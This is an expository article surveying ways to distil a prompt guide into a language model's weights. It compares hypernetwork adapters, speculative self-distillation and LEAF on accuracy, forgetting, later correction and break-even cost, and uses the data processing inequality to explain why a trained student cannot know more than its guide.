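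$$\mathbb{E}_{c,x,y}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta(y \mid x,c) \,\|\, p_{\theta + H_\phi(c)}(y \mid x)\right)\right]$$

where $H_\phi(c)$ is the adapter for text $c$. Only the hypernetwork's weights $\phi$ change during training, and the target model's weights $\theta$ stay fixed.

Training the hypernetwork on about 3.2 million texts took five days on eight H200 GPUs. It can produce an adapter in under a second. On the reading test, the model with the adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. On one test with longer documents, the adapter recovered 86% of the prompted score, compared with 75% for ordinary distillation on 25 questions. On another, it recovered 48%, compared with 53% for ordinary distillation.

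These tests measure the transfer of facts, and no experts took part. Most of the training questions came from instructions that asked for fact-seeking questions, such as "Who is X?". A guide to diagnosis contains rules for weighing evidence, and there is no reason to assume that a hypernetwork trained on factual questions could put such rules into an adapter.

The method also suits a developer with thousands of texts better than one with a single guide. Training the hypernetwork took 960 GPU-hours. Ordinary distillation with 100 questions took about ten and a half minutes per passage, so the same GPU time would cover roughly 5,500 passages. A developer with one guide can use many more than 100 questions, and Charakorn and colleagues expect that with hundreds or thousands, ordinary distillation would outperform the hypernetwork.

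### Letting the teacher write the decisive words

When a student writes its own answers, the teacher may have little left to correct later in the answer. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the student is asked about the marketing team in a fictional company's memo. The student writes "Marketing team is" and continues with a generic description, where the teacher would have described the team's leadership. But after several generic words, the teacher's most likely continuation is generic too. On chemistry questions, the average divergence between the two models beyond token 512 was about a seventeenth of what it was at tokens 5 to 8.

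In their method, the student writes by default, but the teacher writes the next token wherever the two models disagree strongly. Training still adjusts the student at every token. One of their measures of disagreement is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares the student's probabilities $P$ and the teacher's probabilities $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

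The divergence runs from 0 to about 0.69. Suppose the student gives "responsible" a probability of 90% and "led" 10%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.37, which is above the threshold of 0.30 used for the company memo, so the teacher writes the token. If the student's probabilities were 60% and 40% and the teacher's 70% and 30%, the divergence would be less than 0.01 and the student would write the token.

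Talaei and colleagues tested the method on the memo, a Wikipedia article about a recent cyclone, and undergraduate chemistry questions. Its accuracy was at most 1.4 points below that of fully on-policy training, and sometimes slightly above it, with 38% to 69% fewer training tokens. On chemistry, the time needed fell from 414 minutes to 130, but the method used two GPUs instead of one, so GPU time fell by only 37%.

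The memo and the article test the transfer of facts, while the chemistry questions also require some problem-solving skill. No experts took part in training. The teacher's prompt contained the correct answer to each training question instead of a guide, so the chemistry task required 2,674 reference answers. If an expert had to write them, the method would reduce compute but not her work.

### Remembered attempts

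A model can also produce its own guidance from its past mistakes. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, LEAF, in which the model tries each training problem 20 times. Its prompt usually includes its previous answer, the verdict on it, and any feedback, such as failed software tests. The model starts afresh every five attempts so that it doesn't keep refining a bad idea.

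The developer then collects the prompts that led to a correct answer. The teacher sees one of these prompts, while the student sees only the problem and writes its own answer. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

On new problems in mathematics, programming and science, LEAF raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 59.4% to 64.7%, compared with 63.1% for GRPO. Fine-tuning on rewritten correct answers from the same attempts lowered the average to 58.2%, so correct answers alone evidently didn't produce LEAF's gain. The difference between fine-tuning and LEAF was largest on MATH-500, where the untrained model scored 84.1%, the fine-tuned model 76.9% and the LEAF model 91.9%.

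The memory of one problem contains no facts about the next, so the student seems to have learned a behaviour, perhaps checking its work. Its answers grew to 1.6 times their original length, on average, across the two models tested. Methods that lengthened the answers generally improved results more, so a fair comparison would also give the untrained model more room to reason.

Programs graded the mathematics and code, and a language model graded the science answers. Together they gave about 27,600 verdicts on the 1,378 training problems, far more than a few experts could supply.

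Memory did reduce the number of verdicts needed to find correct answers. Without it, models tend to repeat their mistakes. On a set of short Python tasks, 77% of Qwen3-8B's failed programs produced exactly the same failing output as an earlier attempt. With memory, the models solved as many problems as independent sampling did, using about a quarter of the verdicts. An expert would benefit too, since she wouldn't have to read the same mistake repeatedly. But the saving came from feedback in the prompt, before any weights had changed.

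### Testing the student

Besides scoring well without the guide, the student should apply the guidance to new situations and keep its other abilities, and the developer should be able to correct it later.

Most tests so far use situations similar to those in training. The shopping task has new customers but the same 30 rules, the memo test has new questions about the same memo, and LEAF's test problems come from the same three subjects as its training problems. A harder test for a medical guide would use patients for whom two rules conflict, or diseases absent from the invented questions. Nguyen and colleagues tested their prompted guide on 679 new diseases, and a student model trained on that guide should be given the same test.

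Training can also damage unrelated abilities. Talaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the chemistry questions, then gave it six general tests, including IFEval, which checks whether a model follows exact instructions such as a word limit.

| Training | Chemistry | IFEval | Average of six general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 72.9 | 66.0 |
| On the teacher's answers | 65.3 | 48.4 | 59.3 |
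| On the student's own answers | 71.0 | 49.5 | 61.5 |
| Speculative Self-Distillation | 73.5 | 66.8 | 64.6 |

The damage was uneven, which the averages don't show. After training on its own answers, the model lost 23 points on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, and less than 5 on any other test. A hospital that relied on the model to fill in forms exactly would notice the drop immediately.

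The advantage of Speculative Self-Distillation is uncertain because it used a lower learning rate than the other methods, and a lower rate may itself reduce forgetting. Talaei and colleagues also chose each method's settings using the same chemistry questions on which they report results. Forgetting also depends on the model. With Qwen3-4B, the general scores hardly changed under any method.

Ye and colleagues also found less forgetting when the student wrote its own answers. After training on the safety prompt, this student kept its medical accuracy and scored about four points higher on medical questions than a student trained on the teacher's answers. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports the same advantage when training moves accumulated experience into a model's weights. But this approach does not always prevent forgetting. Adhinarta and colleagues found large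 losses on other sciences after self-distillation, in which the student also writes its own answers.

Irrelevant guidance can also do harm. Charakorn and colleagues replaced the passages in their reading test with the sentence "You are a useful assistant." The untrained model scored 0.20 on the questions with that sentence in its prompt, but 0.10 with an adapter made from the same sentence. Ordinary distillation caused no such drop. The hypernetwork that made the adapter had trained only on questions about the text it was given, so its adapters may make the model treat every question as if it were about that text.

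### Correcting a rule after training

If a recommended dose changes after training, a developer who has kept the original model and the guide can edit the guide and train the original model again. Training the current student on the new dose alone would take less compute, but the student might then stop following other rules. Asawa and colleagues leave interference between updates to future work.

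An adapter is easier to correct because the original weights stay unchanged. The developer can replace the adapter with a new one, which a hypernetwork can produce in under a second.

Several adapters can also work together if their contents don't conflict. For long texts, Charakorn and colleagues' method makes one adapter for each chunk and joins them. On a test that hid a four-digit number in irrelevant text, the model found the number almost every time with up to 40 chunks, though training had used at most eight. But the other chunks didn't contradict the number. If one adapter contained the old dose and another the new one, nothing would show the model which dose was current.

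A direct test of revision would train a student on one dose of a drug, then on a different dose, and check that every answer about the drug changes and no other answer does. Checking the other answers matters just as much, because a student that forgot its other rules could still give the new dose perfectly.

### When training pays for itself

Moving a guide into the weights costs money once and then saves money on every query. The number of queries needed to break even is

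$$N = \frac{F}{Lp - d}$$

where $F$ is the one-off cost, $L$ is the length of the guide in tokens, $p$ is the price of an input token, and $d$ is any increase in the cost of an answer after training.

Suppose input tokens cost $1 per million, or $0.10 if the provider caches the guide. Suppose also that compute costs $100 and an expert spends 50 hours at $100 an hour testing the trained model. Talaei and colleagues' chemistry run took about four GPU-hours, so at $3 per GPU-hour, $100 would cover several runs with a small model. The table also assumes that answers stay the same length, that the trained model costs no more to run than the original, and that the guide doesn't change.

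| Guide | Saving per query | Queries to recover compute | Queries to recover compute and expert testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens | $0.005 | 20,000 | 1.02 million |
| 5,000 tokens, cached | $0.0005 | 200,000 | 10.2 million |
| 20,000 tokens | $0.02 | 5,000 | 255,000 |
| 20,000 tokens, cached | $0.002 | 50,000 | 2.55 million |

Most of the cost of training and testing is the expert's time. At 100,000 queries a month, removing a 5,000-token guide from the prompt saves enough to cover that cost in about ten months, if the prompt isn't cached. If the guide changes every three months and each version needs the same tests, the savings never cover the cost.

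Longer answers can also reduce or cancel the saving. If answers grow from 1,000 to 1,600 tokens, the same ratio as in LEAF, and output tokens cost $5 per million, each answer costs $0.003 more. For the uncached 5,000-token guide, the saving falls to $0.002 per query and the break-even point rises to 2.55 million queries. With caching, the trained model costs more per query than the model with the guide in its prompt.

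Training recovers its cost sooner when a system processes the guide many times per task. In the rare-disease case described earlier, a 5,000-token guide would add $0.15 per patient without caching. The developer would recover the $5,100 after 34,000 patients, which is still a lot for a rare-disease service.

Another reason to train is that a smaller model may be unable to use a guide that works for a larger one. When Ye and colleagues put Qwen3-8B's notes on mathematics problems into smaller models' prompts, the notes could lower their scores. Training the smaller models to match Qwen3-8B, which had the notes in its own prompt, raised their scores. A cheaper alternative to training is to add only the relevant examples to each prompt. On the chemistry questions, adding four similar solved questions brought Qwen3-4B to 65.9%, close to the 66.3% it reached after Speculative Self-Distillation.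 With Qwen3-14B, however, adding examples reached only 58.4%, compared with 75.5% for training.

### Why the student knows no more than the guide

None of this gives the model new information from the expert. The student learns about her views only through the teacher's answers, and those depend on the guide and on what the teacher already knew. If $E$ stands for the expert's views, $G$ for the guide and $S$ for the trained student, then for a given starting model

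$$I(E;S) \le I(E;G)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.

For example, suppose a guide omits the warning that a drug is dangerous for patients who take warfarin. Among 16,000 invented patients, hundreds may take warfarin. Unless the teacher's earlier training covered the danger, it will recommend the drug to all of them, and the student will learn to do the same. Adding more invented patients would make the student repeat the mistake more consistently.

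The inequality allows a student model to outscore the prompted model, as Ye and colleagues' student models did. A prompted model may fail to apply some rules in its guide, and practice can help a student apply more of them. A larger teacher can also pass on its own abilities. But a fact that only the expert knows has to reach the model through something she writes or judges.

A specialist can also give feedback more easily before training than after. She could read the whole rare-disease guide and notice a missing warning. Once the guide is in the weights, she has to find the gap by reading the model's answers. If she spends her 50 hours of testing on 50 answers, and each has an independent 2% chance of showing the gap, there is a 36% chance that none of them will show it.
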